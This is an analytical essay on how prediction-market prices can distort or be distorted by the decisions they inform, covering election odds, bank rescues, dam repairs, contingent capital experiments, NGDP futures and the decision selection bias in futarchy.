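Odds might also affect whether people accept a result. Dean Logan, who runs elections in Los Angeles County, said in a webinar that early returns in the June 2026 mayoral primary had differed from market expectations. According to Votebeat, he said this had made people suspicious of normal ballot counting. His account is an anecdote, and California's slow counts might have made people suspicious even without the markets.

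### Officials, donors and journalists

A single official can affect an election more than thousands of voters can, so if officials respond even slightly to published odds, the effect could be large. The best-known case is that of James Comey, the FBI director in 2016. Days before the election, he wrote to Congress that he had reopened an investigation into Hillary Clinton's emails. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* quotes a New York Times article reporting that Comey later acknowledged his assumption that Clinton would win had been a factor in his sending the letter.

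Comey's account is better evidence than a price and an action that coincide, because he was describing his own reasons. If his letter hurt Clinton, the widespread confidence in her victory was partly self-defeating. But he could have got that confidence from polls, newspapers or colleagues, and his account doesn't show what he would have done had the published odds been 60%.

Westwood and colleagues cite research by Diana Mutz on how election coverage affects donations, and by Enos and Hersh on how campaigns behave when they think a race is close. These studies concern news coverage and perceived closeness in general, so they don't measure how much less a donor gives when a candidate's contract falls from 40 cents to 20.

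It is easier to count how often journalists use odds than to find out how the odds change what they do. In the last three months of the 2016 campaign, American cable news mentioned election probabilities about 16 times a day, and CNN now has a partnership with Kalshi. But Hall describes a morning in October 2012 when a large order raised Mitt Romney's price on InTrade from about 41 cents to almost 49, with no apparent news to explain it. The price soon fell back, and the media barely noticed.

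### Biden's withdrawal and the focal-point argument

The most suggestive recent case is Joe Biden's withdrawal from the 2024 presidential race. Before his debate with Donald Trump on 27 June, traders on Polymarket put the chance that he would withdraw at about 19%. That rose to 33% during the debate and to about 50% by the following day, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited by Nechepurenko. Biden withdrew on 21 July.

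Donors and party officials deciding whether to abandon Biden could see both these odds and the debate. A donor who stopped giving on 28 June may have been reacting to the market, to Biden's performance, or to what other donors were telling her. The donors' and officials' plans may also have moved the odds, because traders had every reason to find out about them. Nechepurenko acknowledges that one can't tell from the evidence whether the market hastened the withdrawal.

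Nechepurenko, a researcher at a company in Dubai, argues that a public price can nevertheless matter as a focal point, the economist Thomas Schelling's term for an option that people choose because they expect others to choose it. Suppose a hundred donors each privately think that their candidate should step aside, but none wants to say so first. If they all see a price of 50 cents on his withdrawal, and know that the others see it, each can infer that others probably agree. Like the price of the concert hall contract, this price could move the group from one fixed point to another, even if it was initially inaccurate.

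The argument is coherent, but the debate is a poor example because millions of people watched Biden on television and knew that others were watching too. Donors already had a public event to coordinate around. A price should matter more when people have only private impressions, such as rumours about a candidate's health. Nechepurenko also notes that price gaps between exchanges make any one price a weaker focal point.

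He also claims that political elites respond to odds much more than voters do. One of the two studies he cites for this, by Rothschild and Malhotra, surveyed the general public and didn't test elites.

Nechepurenko proposes a "Signal Credibility Index" to predict which price movements people will act on. It multiplies three measures, which are whether the movement persists, how one-sided the trading was, and how widely positions were spread among traders. He applies it to three events using trading data from Tsang and Yang. The contract on Trump winning the election rose by 11 points after the debate but was only 2 points above its starting price after four hours. It rose by almost 11 points after the attempt to assassinate Trump on 13 July and stayed there. The index is about 0.15 for the debate, which Nechepurenko calls a weak signal, and 0.68 for the assassination attempt, which he calls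 a strong one.

Those scores rest partly on assumptions. Tsang and Yang don't report how concentrated traders' positions were, so Nechepurenko assumed the same moderate level for every event, and he judged from their descriptions how one-sided the trading was. He didn't compare the scores with donations, endorsements or news coverage, so "strong" is his prediction of how people would respond.

The debate score also comes from the wrong contract for judging Biden's position. It is based on the price of a Trump victory, which jumped and then fell back, rather than the price of a Biden withdrawal, which rose from 19% to 50%. Nechepurenko treats the fall in Trump's price as a sign that the rise in the withdrawal price was a weak signal. But Trump's price might have fallen because traders expected a stronger Democratic opponent, in which case the withdrawal odds were being taken seriously.

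The experimental figures for estimating the slope for an election contract therefore cover only voters, and the largest, a 7-point drop in turnout, comes from a game. For donors, officials and journalists, there are the Comey and Biden cases and some research on related questions, but no figure for how they respond to a market price.

A campaign could start to measure how its own donors respond to published odds without deceiving anyone. When a contract trades at 60 cents on one exchange and 66 cents on another, the campaign could name the first exchange and its price in a randomly chosen half of its fundraising letters, and the second exchange and its price in the rest. Because the gap is only 6 points, the campaign would need a very large mailing list to detect a difference in donations.

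## When an authority corrects what the price warns of

Voters and donors might not react to a market price, but a public authority can announce in advance that it will. Suppose an old dam has a 30% chance of failing this year if left alone and a 2% chance if repaired. A failure would cost $100 million and the repair costs $8 million, so repair is worthwhile if the chance of failure without it is above 10%. The authority in charge has no engineers but believes traders know the dam's condition, so it announces that it will repair the dam if a contract on failure trades above 10 cents.

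If traders expect a repair, the contract is worth 2 cents. But at 2 cents the authority does nothing, and the dam has a 30% chance of failing. If traders expect no repair, the contract is worth 30 cents, but that price triggers the repair, which lowers the contract's value to 2 cents. The response function is 30% for prices up to 10 cents and 2% for higher prices. Like the one the charity's director created, it jumps downward and has no fixed point.

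A price can be consistent only if traders are unsure what the authority will do, and that can happen only at its threshold. If the authority repairs the dam with probability q when the price is exactly 10 cents, the chance of failure is

0.02q + 0.30(1 − q) = 0.30 − 0.28q,

which equals 10% when q is about 71%. So the only consistent price is 10 cents, and it requires the authority to leave the dam alone two times in seven. The repair would prevent an average loss of $28 million for $8 million, so leaving it undone that often costs the authority $5.7 million on average.

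This price doesn't show how dangerous the dam would be without a repair. The contract would also trade at 10 cents if the unrepaired dam had a 50% chance of failing and traders thought a repair 83% likely, or if it had a 15% chance and they thought a repair 38% likely. One in ten of these dams would fail, so the prices would be perfectly calibrated, but the authority would learn only that the chance of failure without a repair was at least 10%.

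An authority that sees only the price can't treat these dams differently. If it repairs 71% of all dams that trade at 10 cents, the contract on the most dangerous one is worth almost 16 cents, so 10 cents is no longer a consistent price for it.

### Steering by inflation forecasts

Central banks run into the same circularity when they use other people's forecasts to set policy. Suppose a bank wants inflation of 2%, and inflation will reach 4% unless the bank acts. For simplicity, assume that each percentage point it adds to interest rates lowers inflation by one point. If private forecasters expect the bank to succeed, they will forecast 2%. They would also forecast 2% if inflation were going to reach 6% without action, or if no action were needed. The bank therefore couldn't use their forecasts to work out how much to raise rates, which it needs to know to hit its target.

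In *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy*, Bernanke and Woodford (1997) analysed this problem in a more realistic model, where prices adjust slowly and shocks hit both supply and demand. They found that strict targeting of private forecasts is typically inconsistent with a rational expectations equilibrium, in which forecasts remain right on average after the bank reacts to them.

A bank could settle for partial success. In the simple example, suppose it raises rates by four points for every point of forecast inflation above 2%. The consistent forecast is then 2.4%, because the bank responds by raising rates 1.6 points, which leaves inflation at 2.4%. If it instead raises rates by 19 points for every point above 2%, the forecast is 2.1%. But a shock half as large would produce a forecast of 2.05%, and one 50% larger would produce 2.15%. Rounding the forecasts to one decimal place would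 hide most of the difference.

Bernanke and Woodford likewise warn that policies close to strict targeting are likely to have undesirable properties. They find that forecast-based rules in general are especially prone to having more than one equilibrium. They conclude that private forecasts may be useful, but a central bank must ultimately rely on an explicit model of the economy, which in the dam's case would mean hiring engineers.

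### Sick banks that trade like sound ones

In *Market-Based Corrective Actions*, Bond, Goldstein and Prescott (2009) show how good the engineers have to be, using a general case that includes regulators who rescue banks and company boards that replace a bad chief executive.

Suppose a regulator wants to rescue any bank worth less than 50, and a rescue adds 10 to the bank's value. At a price of 55, the bank could be worth 45 with traders expecting a rescue, or it could be worth 55 and not need one. Every price between 50 and 60 is ambiguous in this way. A price below 50 means the bank needs a rescue, and a price above 60 means it doesn't.

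The regulator also has inspectors, whose estimate of a bank's value may be off by any amount up to a limit κ. Bond and colleagues show that an equilibrium with the right rescues exists if

κ < T/2,

where T is the amount that a rescue adds to the value of a bank at the threshold. Here T is 10, so the inspectors must never be wrong by more than 5. Suppose they can be wrong by up to 4 and put a bank at 47. Its value is then between 43 and 51, which doesn't settle whether it needs a rescue. The price of 55 doesn't settle it either. But together they do, because 45 is in the inspectors' range and 55 is not.

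If the inspectors could be wrong by 6, an estimate of 50 would fit both banks, and this example would have no equilibrium. Bond and colleagues interpret this as a breakdown of trade, in which dealers refuse to quote prices for banks in the ambiguous range because they would lose money.

In their model, traders know the bank's value perfectly, but the regulator still needs fairly good information of its own. Exactly how good depends on the convenient assumption that inspectors never make errors far larger than usual, which real inspectors occasionally do.

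When the inspectors are only just accurate enough, the equilibrium with the right rescues exists, but there can be others in which the regulator makes mistakes. If traders think it might rescue some banks worth slightly more than 50, the prices of those banks rise to match those of sick banks worth only a few points less. The inspectors can't always tell such similar banks apart, so the regulator does rescue some of the sound ones. Bond and colleagues find that a regulator who watches share prices may rescue too many banks, while one who watches the price of debt may rescue too few. Watching both prices removes these bad equilibria, as does publishing the inspectors' estimate before trading. Neither helps if the inspectors are too inaccurate, and banks might be less open with inspectors who publish what they find.

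None of this arises if the intervention makes the security less valuable. If a regulator protects depositors by selling off a troubled bank's assets cheaply, shareholders lose, so the worse the bank's condition, the lower its share price. The regulator can then infer that condition from the price without inspectors.

Some evidence suggests that expected rescues affect prices. Bond and colleagues cite a 2001 study by DeYoung and others, which found that when a weak bank did worse than expected in a regulator's examination, the price of its debt rose. Traders may have expected the regulator to step in.

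Bond and colleagues also propose a prediction market on the intervention itself. If the share price is 55, the bank is worth 45 when a contract that pays $1 for a rescue trades near $1, and 55 when the contract trades near zero. In their model, adding this market leaves only the equilibrium with the right rescues, however bad the inspectors are. The market only works if outsiders can verify the intervention, and they note that futures on the Federal Reserve's interest rate already serve this purpose for monetary policy.

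A contract on repair is less reliable for the dam, even in theory. In the model, a bank that was worse before its rescue is still worth less afterwards, but a repaired dam has a 2% chance of failing whatever its earlier condition. A failure price of 2 cents with a repair price of $1 could therefore mean either that the dam is dangerous and needs the repair, or that it is sound and traders expect the authority to repair it by mistake. If the authority takes the high repair price as a sign of danger, it will repair a sound dam needlessly, as the traders expected.

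### Traders who lose by revealing what they know

So far, the price has reflected what traders know, but they must also have a reason to trade on it. Suppose the dam contract stands at 8 cents because most traders underestimate the danger, and an engineer knows that the true probability is 30%. She gains by buying at 8 or 9 cents, as long as the authority does nothing. If her purchases push the price to 11 cents, the authority repairs the dam and her contracts are worth 2 cents each. She therefore does best to stop buying at 10 cents, so the authority doesn't learn the true probability and doesn't repair the dam.

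Bond and Goldstein (2009), in *Using Market Prices as a Guide for Government Intervention*, model a similar effect. When a government corrects problems based on prices, it can weaken speculators' incentive to trade on their information. Siemroth (2018), in *The informational content of prices when policy makers react to financial markets*, derives a general condition for prices to reveal what traders know, and finds that prices may not reveal it if the policy punishes traders for revealing it.

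This work also complicates the advice to publish the inspectors' estimate. Bond and Goldstein, in *Government Intervention and Information Aggregation by Prices* (2015), conclude that a government should limit its transparency in some respects. The earlier model could recommend openness because it assumed that traders' knowledge would reach the price.

Companies have this problem too. Siemroth (2021), in *When Can Decision Makers Learn from Financial Market Prices?*, shows that some companies' internal prediction markets are badly designed for the same purpose. For instance, a contract on whether a project will miss its deadline has the same problem as the dam example if managers add staff whenever the price is high. Employees who know the project is in trouble would be buying a contract that becomes worthless once managers believe them.

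### Laboratory tests with bank capital

The closest thing to a test of these theories involves contingent capital bonds, which convert into shares when the bank that issued them gets into trouble, so that it no longer owes the debt. European banks have issued many of them since the 2008 financial crisis. According to the Cleveland Fed's *Using Economic Experiments to Improve Contingent Convertible Capital Bonds* (2018), all the bonds issued by then used accounting figures as the trigger for conversion. These figures can be badly out of date. American commercial banks that failed in the crisis had, on average, positive capital on their books when they closed, yet the losses averaged about 25% of their assets.

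Share prices react faster, so some economists have proposed using them as the trigger. No bank had tried this, so *An Experimental Analysis of Contingent Capital with Market-Price Triggers* (Davis, Korenok and Prescott, 2013) tested it on 424 students in 34 laboratory sessions. In each round, ten traders had 110 seconds to trade an asset whose basic value was between $2 and $8 in laboratory money. Six were told this value and four were told a figure 60 cents lower. This difference gave the traders a reason to trade, and none of them knew which group they were in.

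A conversion was the right decision if the basic value was below $5. In some sessions, the conversion happened automatically when the median trading price was below $5. In others, three students acting as regulators decided whether to convert. They saw the median price but not the basic value, and earned $10 in laboratory money for a correct decision. The conversion raised the asset's value by $2 in half of the conditions and lowered it by $2 in the rest.

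If conversion raises an asset's value, an automatic trigger can leave no consistent price, as with the dam. An asset worth $3.50 without conversion would be worth $5.50 with it, but a price of $5.50 is too high to trigger the conversion. If conversion lowers the value, there can be two consistent prices. An asset worth $5.50 without conversion may trade at $5.50, or traders may expect a conversion and price it at $3.50, which triggers the conversion.

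Both problems appeared in the results. The table gives the share of wrong decisions when the basic value was within 60 cents of the threshold.

| Who decides | Effect of conversion | Errors just below $5 | Errors just above $5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic trigger | Raises value | 58% | about 8% |
| Automatic trigger | Lowers value | 0% | 67% |
| Regulator | Raises value | 34% | 50% |
| Regulator | Lowers value | at least 7% | 45% |

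The last row was surprising because theory predicts that a regulator can work out the basic value when conversion lowers it. The students seem to have used a cutoff of $5 instead. Errors also occurred over a wider range of values with a regulator, and Davis and colleagues concluded that using one was no improvement on the automatic trigger.

They then added the market on the intervention that Bond and colleagues had proposed. Traders could buy and sell tickets that paid $1 if the regulator converted. When conversion raised the asset's value, the tickets brought prices much closer to the correct ones, and regulators made fewer mistakes at most values. But just above $5, where regulators had made the most mistakes, the average ticket cost 52 cents, which gave them almost no information, and they made as many mistakes as before. When conversion lowered the value, the average ticket in that range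 cost 62 cents and pointed to the wrong decision.

This doesn't quite refute the theory, which assumes that traders collectively know the value. Near the threshold, some students couldn't tell from their own figure whether the value was above or below $5, so the tickets may have reflected uncertainty about the value as well as confusion about the regulator. The errors may also matter less than the percentages suggest. In the experiment, a wrong decision cost the regulator the same whether the value was $4.95 or $2, but an authority that fails to repair a dam with an 11% chance of failing loses only $1 million on average. The Cleveland Fed reports that both methods worked quite well further from the threshold.

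A second experiment, with 234 students, tested whether better-informed regulators would do better. Each regulator had a 50% chance of seeing the true value, and traders didn't know who had seen it. As the Cleveland Fed describes it, traders tended to act as if regulators always knew the value, so their prices misled the regulators who didn't. When conversion raised the value, these mistakes outweighed the benefit of the extra information, and the automatic trigger still did better. Following Bond and colleagues' advice to have good inspectors could therefore make prices worse if traders overestimate what the inspectors know.

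In some sessions, regulators could also pay to wait for better information, and they did so too often. Davis and Prescott (2017), in *Fixed Prices and Regulatory Discretion as Triggers for Contingent Capital Conversion*, found that across the experiment's conditions, regulators made fewer errors than the automatic trigger when conversion lowered the value and more when conversion raised it. The dam resembles the cases where conversion raised the value, because the intervention removes the bad news from the price.

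### Responding gradually

The dam's price has no ordinary fixed point because the authority's response jumps at 10 cents. Suppose it instead commits to repairing the dam with a probability that rises steadily from zero at 5 cents to 100% at 15 cents. Each dam then has one consistent price:

| Chance of failing without repair | Price | Chance of repair |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 9.3 cents | 43% |
| 30% | 11.6 cents | 66% |
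| 50% | 12.8 cents | 78% |

These prices reveal the danger, since anyone who knows the rule can work out that a price of 11.6 cents means the dam has a 30% chance of failing without repair. But once the authority knows this, it will want to repair the dam for certain, and the price is correct only if the authority leaves the dam alone a third of the time. If traders suspect that it will break its commitment and make the repair, they will push the price down, and the price will again fail to reveal the danger.

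Bond and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable when an authority bases its decision only on the price of one security. A binding rule can make prices reveal everything, but then the authority can't always act as it would like. In the bank example, the authority must depart from its preferred decision over a range of bank values at least 10 wide.

The rule also turns large differences in danger into small differences in price. The prices for the dams with a 30% and a 50% chance of failing are about 1.2 cents apart, which is less than the average overpricing of 10-cent contracts on Kalshi.

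Varying the size of the repair would be easier to defend than a lottery. The authority might lower the reservoir by a metre for every cent the price rises. This works only if small repairs cost little. Bond and colleagues cite work by Birchler and Facchinetti showing that if an intervention has any fixed cost, sick and sound firms can again have the same price, even when the authority can choose exactly how much to do. An authority that has to hire a contractor before it can lower the water would sensibly do nothing about small risks, so the size of its repair would again jump once the risk was large enough to act on.

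### Cancelling the bets if the authority acts

The 10-cent price combines the danger of the dam with the chance of a repair. An exchange can separate the two by cancelling and refunding all bets if the authority repairs the dam. Traders then only have to consider what happens without a repair, so the contract is worth 30 cents, and the authority can see that a repair is needed.

But if traders are certain that the authority will repair the dam at that price, they know they will get their money back whatever they pay. Someone who buys at 90 cents or sells at 20 loses nothing, so nobody has a reason to correct a wrong price. The method recovers the 30% only if the dam might go unrepaired.

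The authority could promise to leave one dam in twenty alone, chosen at random. This would cost it $1 million on average for a dam like this one, much less than the $5.7 million it loses with the ordinary contract. But traders would have little incentive to set the right price. A trader who could buy at 20 cents would expect to gain 10 cents if the bet stood, but only half a cent after allowing for the 95% chance of a refund, so a fee of 1 cent would be enough to stop her.

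It would also be hard to explain to people living below the dam why a lottery had left it unrepaired. Budget disputes and legal delays might provide enough uncertainty without a lottery, as long as they are unrelated to the dam's condition. If delays mostly affect dams that engineers consider safe, the contract's price reflects the risk at those dams, which could be far below 30%.

### Letting trades set the policy

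The economist Scott Sumner has argued since the late 1980s for a system in which the central bank doesn't have to interpret a market price. The bank would choose a target for nominal GDP, the money value of everything a country produces, and offer to buy or sell futures contracts on nominal GDP at the target level. People who expect nominal GDP to exceed the target would buy contracts, which would automatically make the bank withdraw money from the economy, while sales to the bank would make it add money. Trading would continue until nobody expected to profit from it.

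The circularity objection is that if people trust the bank to hit its target, they expect no profit from trading, so they don't trade. The bank then learns nothing, does nothing and misses the target. Sumner replies that this objection treats the price as the source of information, but in his scheme the price is fixed, and traders influence policy through how much they buy and sell. If they all stay out and money is too loose, the contract is worth more than its price, so someone has a reason to buy.

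The same scheme could work for the dam. Suppose the authority sells failure contracts at a fixed 10 cents and, for every 1,000 it sells, does enough maintenance to reduce the danger by one percentage point. If traders know the danger is 30%, they have a reason to keep buying until they hold 20,000 contracts and the danger has fallen to 10%. If the danger started at 50%, they would buy 40,000. The authority learns the initial danger from the number of contracts sold, and by then it has already done the maintenance.

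Sumner's reply deals with the logical problem, but the traders are still poorly paid. They buy at 10 cents, and once they have bought enough, the contracts are worth 10 cents. An engineer who spent a month inspecting the dam would make no profit if other traders went on to buy enough contracts, so she might leave the inspection to someone else. Transaction costs matter less, because if buying a contract costs an extra cent, informed traders stop when the danger is 11%, close to the target. The authority could encourage research by paying generous interest on traders' deposits, but this would also attract people who know nothing about dams.

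## Markets conditional on each possible action

Cancelling the bets on the dam if the authority repairs it limits the market to the option of not repairing. A decision market does the same for every option. The exchange opens a market for each action and, once the decision maker has chosen, refunds the bets in every market except the one for the chosen action.

Suppose the chair of a company is deciding whether to sack its chief executive. Traders in the "sacked" market buy contracts that will pay the value of one share in six months. If the chair keeps him, a trader who paid x gets x back, so her average profit is

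P(sacking) × (average share value given a sacking − x).

This is zero when x equals the average share value given a sacking. A lower chance of a sacking doesn't change that price, but it gives traders less reason to correct a wrong one, as with the dam.

In his slides, Hanson gets the same price by dividing up a dollar instead of giving refunds. His example is a president who may move troops and end up in a war. Anyone can exchange $1 for two claims, one that pays $1 if the troops move and one that pays $1 if they don't. A trader can then split the "troops move" claim into "troops move and war" and "troops move and no war". Suppose people swap 100 "troops move and war" claims for 30 "troops move" claims. If the troops don't move, all the swapped claims are worthless, as if nobody had traded. If they do move, the swap is fair only if war then has a 30% chance, so the exchange rate is the probability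 of war given that the troops move.

### When the choice is itself news

The average value of a firm's shares in cases where its chief executive is sacked may differ from the value that sacking the chief executive would produce. The blogger Dynomight, a persistent critic of acting on conditional prices, gives the example of a chair who would sack the chief executive only while also intending to harm the firm.

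Suppose that replacing the chief executive would raise the value of a share from $100 to $105. Traders think there is a 10% chance that a rumour is true that the chair hates him and wants to ruin the company to destroy his wealth. If it is true, she will sack him and also do other damage worth $35 a share. If it is false, she will keep him. The "sacked" contract is then worth $70 and the "kept" contract $100. Both prices are correct, but subtracting one from the other suggests that sacking him costs $30 a share, when the sacking by itself would add $5.

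The example still works if a well-meaning chair might sack him. If she had a 10% chance of doing so, then out of 100 chairs, 10 hostile ones and 9 well-meaning ones would sack him, and the "sacked" contract would be worth about $87.

Statisticians write P(A | B) for the probability of A given that B happens, and P(A | do(B)) for the probability of A if someone makes B happen. Conditional prices estimate P(A | B), but a decision maker usually wants P(A | do(B)). Decision selection bias is the gap between the two. For example, people with high levels of vitamin D are only about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they also tend to be richer and healthier, and randomised trials suggest that taking vitamin D has at most a small effect. A trader should still set a lower price on a contract that pays out if a stranger dies when the stranger has high vitamin D, even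 if she thinks the pills do nothing.

Careful timing removes some of these problems. If the chair decides next week and the contracts pay according to the share price in six months, a later fall in the price can't have caused the sacking. But her motive still affects both her decision and the later share price.

The blogger Anders_H made the general point in 2015, in *Prediction Markets are Confounded*. In his example, the United States would have a two in seven chance of suffering a nuclear attack if someone made Hillary Clinton win the election, and the same chance if someone made Jeb Bush win. But the probabilities conditional on who actually wins differ, so a voter who compared them would wrongly see a reason to prefer one candidate.

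Hanson had been discussing the problem since 1999. *Decision Selection Bias* illustrates it with a graph that plots a company's value if it sacks its chief executive against its value if it doesn't. Traders know only that the true point lies within an oval, with every point equally likely, while the board knows the exact point and picks the better option. The "sacked" price therefore averages the company's value over only the points where sacking is better. In Hanson's example, the company would be worth more on average if it sacked the chief executive, but the price conditional on keeping the chief executive is higher.

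He built that oval as a worst case. When he drew ovals with other correlations, the prices rarely reversed the ranking. That is little evidence of how often real boards know things that traders don't. A board that knew the exact point wouldn't need the market, so the bias causes harm when someone without the board's knowledge acts on the prices.

### The two-coin game

Dynomight's best-known example removes the hidden motives and uses the market prices to make the decision. Coin A has a 60% chance of landing heads. Coin B always lands on the same side, and there is a 59% chance that side is heads. Traders buy contracts on each coin that pay $1 if it lands heads. A day before the markets close, the organiser reveals which side coin B lands on. After they close, he flips the coin with the higher price and refunds all bets on the other.

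Flipping coin A is slightly better for anyone who wants heads and knows nothing more. But a trader who buys B early will get her money back if B turns out never to land heads, because B's price will collapse and the organiser will flip A. If B always lands heads, she wins. She therefore gains from buying B at any price below $1, as long as traders respond correctly when B's bias is revealed.

Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, allows for mistakes. If the organiser ends up flipping the wrong coin with probability α after the reveal, B's fair early price is

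0.59(1 − α) / (0.59(1 − α) + 0.41α).

The numerator is the probability that he flips B and it lands heads, and the denominator is the probability that he flips B.

| Chance that the choice goes wrong | Fair early price of B |
|---|---|
| 1% | 99 cents |
| 10% | 93 cents |
| 25% | 81 cents |
| 40% | 68 cents |
| 49% | 60 cents |

B should therefore trade above A unless the choice after the reveal is barely better than a coin toss.

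Bolton Bailey, a user of the play-money prediction site Manifold, ran the game as an experiment. B's price rose to about 90%, far above A's, although everyone knew that A was more likely to land heads. In Hanson's formula, that price corresponds to an error rate of about 14%. By the close, traders knew what kind of coin B was, and the prices reflected what flipping each coin would do.

Somebody who uses only the closing prices flips B if it always lands heads and A otherwise, so his chance of heads is 0.59 + 0.41 × 0.60, or about 84%. The early prices would mislead someone who had to choose before the reveal, though here they would lower his chance of heads by only one percentage point. With a different trick coin, the loss could be much larger. If B had only a 20% chance of being the kind that always lands heads, its fair early price with a 10% error rate would still be 69 cents, above A's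 60.

Dynomight then described a game in which the bias lasts until the decision. Each day the organiser draws a number from 1 to 30. A 1 closes the markets immediately, a 2 makes him reveal coin B's nature, and any other number changes nothing. The reveal and the close are therefore equally likely to come first, and traders never know whether today's price will determine which coin he flips.

B is now worth about 74 cents before any reveal. Half the time, the markets close first and he flips B, which has a 59% chance of landing heads. Otherwise, the reveal comes first and he flips B only if it is sure to land heads. So when the markets close first, he flips the worse coin because its price is higher. By the same calculation, B's fair price is above 60 cents whenever it has more than about a 43% chance of being a coin that always lands heads.

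### What no payment formula can fix

Dynomight proved that no payment formula can make traders always bid their true expectation of a coin flip's outcome if the exchange must refund them whenever the final price is below some cutoff. In the theorem, a trader pays x, the final price is y, and the outcome z is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The exchange pays her f(x, y, z), which can be any formula that equals x whenever y is below the cutoff c.

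To see why, imagine two traders who both think there is a 40% chance that the price will end below the cutoff. They also agree completely about the remaining cases, in which they expect heads 70% of the time. They disagree only about what the coin would have done in the cancelled cases, where one puts the chance of heads at 50% and the other at 10%. Their overall probabilities of heads are

0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 62% and 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 46%.

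But any formula of this kind offers both traders the same average payment for any given bid, because they disagree only about cases in which they get their money back. The same bid is therefore best for both, and it can't match both of their beliefs.

Dynomight first assumed only that the two traders expected the same average outcome in the uncancelled cases. A reader pointed out that the traders could still disagree about which prices and outcomes would go together, and that some formulas would then pay them differently. Dynomight changed the assumption to full agreement in response.

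The theorem is narrower than its slogan suggests because it concerns bids in a single market. It doesn't show that the worse action will have the higher price, which requires an example such as the two-coin game. One commenter objected that in this game, one market's bets are cancelled in exactly the cases that the other market prices. Dynomight replied that the proof still works if the cutoff is random. The commenter agreed but argued that a decision maker only needs the better action to have the higher price.

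The theorem also requires that bets always be refunded when the price is below the cutoff, so it doesn't apply if the exchange sometimes lets bets stand at low prices. And a trader who thinks the final price has nothing to do with the coin will bid honestly with ordinary refunds, since knowing that the organiser flipped the coin would not change her estimate.

### Bids that trigger the action

Another reply is that bids can be dishonest but won't lead to the wrong action. Suppose traders think a bent coin has a 40% chance of heads, and the organiser will flip it only if its contract ends above 50 cents. A trader can safely pay 45 cents, even though this is more than she thinks the contract is worth. If the price ends at 50 cents or less, she gets a refund. If other people push it above 50, they presumably learned something that makes heads more likely.

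That reasoning fails for whoever pushes the price from 49 cents to 51. Her own trade causes the flip, so unless she knows something new, she will own a contract worth 40 cents. A trader who accidentally raised the price to 51 five minutes before the close should sell rather than be reassured by the high price. So refunds can inflate the price of an action that is unlikely to win, but the inflation should stop just short of making it win.

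Dynomight grants this for a trader who knows she will be the last to bid, but worries that everyone would then wait until the final seconds. In the two-coin game, traders did push B above A with no new information, because they knew the reveal would come before the decision and protect them. The game with the daily draw is a harder case for the reply. A trader who buys B at 65 cents knows her purchase may cause the organiser to flip an unrevealed coin, yet she still makes about 7 cents on average, because the cases in which the reveal comes first outweigh that risk. The bias fades for decisive bids only when traders don't expect to learn anything more before the decision.

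### Hanson's remedies

Hanson agrees that the prices in both coin games are badly biased, but says the bias arises only when three steps happen in this order: traders set the price, information arrives, and then somebody decides. He advises futarchies to avoid that order.

One way to avoid it is to get the decision maker's information into the price beforehand. She can publish what she knows, or the exchange can let her and her advisers trade. Trading also gives her a stake in the decision, which raises the problem of manipulation. A second way is to announce the decision just before making it and to use prices from a short, known period. Hanson suggests paying traders more for information just before that period, so that little new information emerges during it.

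A company could also commit to following the prices. In the example of the hostile chair, suppose she would do her $35 of damage whether or not the chief executive stayed. If the market makes the decision, traders no longer learn anything about her from a sacking. The "sacked" contract is worth 0.9 × 105 + 0.1 × 70 = $101.50 and the "kept" contract is worth 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 65 = $96.50. The $5 difference is the true effect of replacing him.

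For the game with the daily draw, Hanson proposes a market just before each possible decision, with "wait" as a third option. If waiting is free and the organiser opens a new market before every flip, A would be worth 60 cents, B 59 and waiting about 72. Waiting is worth more because half the time it leads to a fully informed choice with an 84% chance of heads, and otherwise it leads to flipping A. This works well in theory, but each market has to attract enough traders to set a sensible price before anyone learns anything new, and there could be dozens of markets if the question stays open for months.

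His last remedy is to make some decisions at random. In a 2006 article he imagined rolling two dice and, on a double one, tossing a coin to decide whether to change a policy. Prices conditional on the double one would then show the policy's effect, because a random choice reveals no information about the policy. But adopting bad policies at random can do a lot of harm. He now suggests that a futarchy should randomly reject about 5% of the proposals it would otherwise accept. He expects this to give good estimates of what happens without a proposal, but admits that it doesn't remove any bias in the estimates of what happens if a proposal is adopted.

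A commenter on *Decision Selection Bias* asked whether the bets would need to be conditional on the rejection being random, and the arithmetic supports this concern. If a proposal has a 50% chance of approval, Hanson's change raises its chance of rejection to 52.5%, and less than one in twenty of those rejections are random. The "rejected" price will therefore mostly reflect whatever made the market turn the proposal down. If approval is 99% likely, about five in six rejections are random, and the price is much closer to the one Hanson wants. His scheme therefore helps least with close decisions, unless the exchange opens a separate market that counts only random rejections.

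### Evidential and causal readings

Critics often describe the problem in terms of decision theory. Evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best news, meaning the one with the highest expected value given that the person performs it. Causal decision theory recommends the act that would cause the best results. In 2017 Caspar Oesterheld, one of the researchers behind the bank-run example, argued that futarchy follows evidential decision theory because it compares conditional probabilities.

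Evidential and causal decision theory disagree about Newcomb's problem. A player can take only a closed box, or take both it and a second box that visibly contains $1,000. Someone who predicts such choices very reliably has already put $1 million in the closed box if she expected him to take only that one, and nothing if she expected him to take both. Under evidential decision theory, he should leave the $1,000, because people who do so are usually rich afterwards. Under causal decision theory, he should take both boxes, because his choice can't change what is in them. Prices in conditional markets would imply a chance of the million close to 100% if he takes one box and close to zero if he takes both, so a player who followed them would leave the $1,000.

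*No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* replies that the organiser can make the prices reflect an action's effects by sometimes choosing at random. He announces that he will cancel all the bets with probability 99.9% and decide as he likes, using the prices, and that otherwise he will choose an action at random and let the bets on it stand. Traders are paid only when the choice was random and so revealed nothing, which means they have to estimate the action's effects. For the company, this would again give prices of $101.50 and $96.50.

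A commenter on that post worked out what this scheme does in Newcomb's problem. If the predictor can't foresee the random draw, the contents of the closed box depend only on what the player does in the other 99.9% of cases. The contents are then the same whichever action he draws, so the two prices are equal and he takes both boxes, as causal decision theory recommends. The predictor knows this and leaves the closed box empty, so both prices fall to zero. If she can foresee the draw, the price is 0% for taking both boxes and 100% for taking only the closed box, so he takes only the closed box and leaves the $1,000.

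The same commenter doubted that "evidential" and "causal" were good names for kinds of market. Evidential and causal decision theory usually agree about everyday decisions, whereas conditional and causal markets can disagree about something as ordinary as a sacking. The theories usually agree because a person deciding for herself usually knows her own motives. A well-meaning chair who followed the evidential theory would sack the chief executive, because she already knows she isn't hostile and the act would tell her nothing new about herself. Traders don't know her motives, so the sacking would give them evidence about those motives. Giving traders the chair's information would solve this problem without changing anyone's decision theory.

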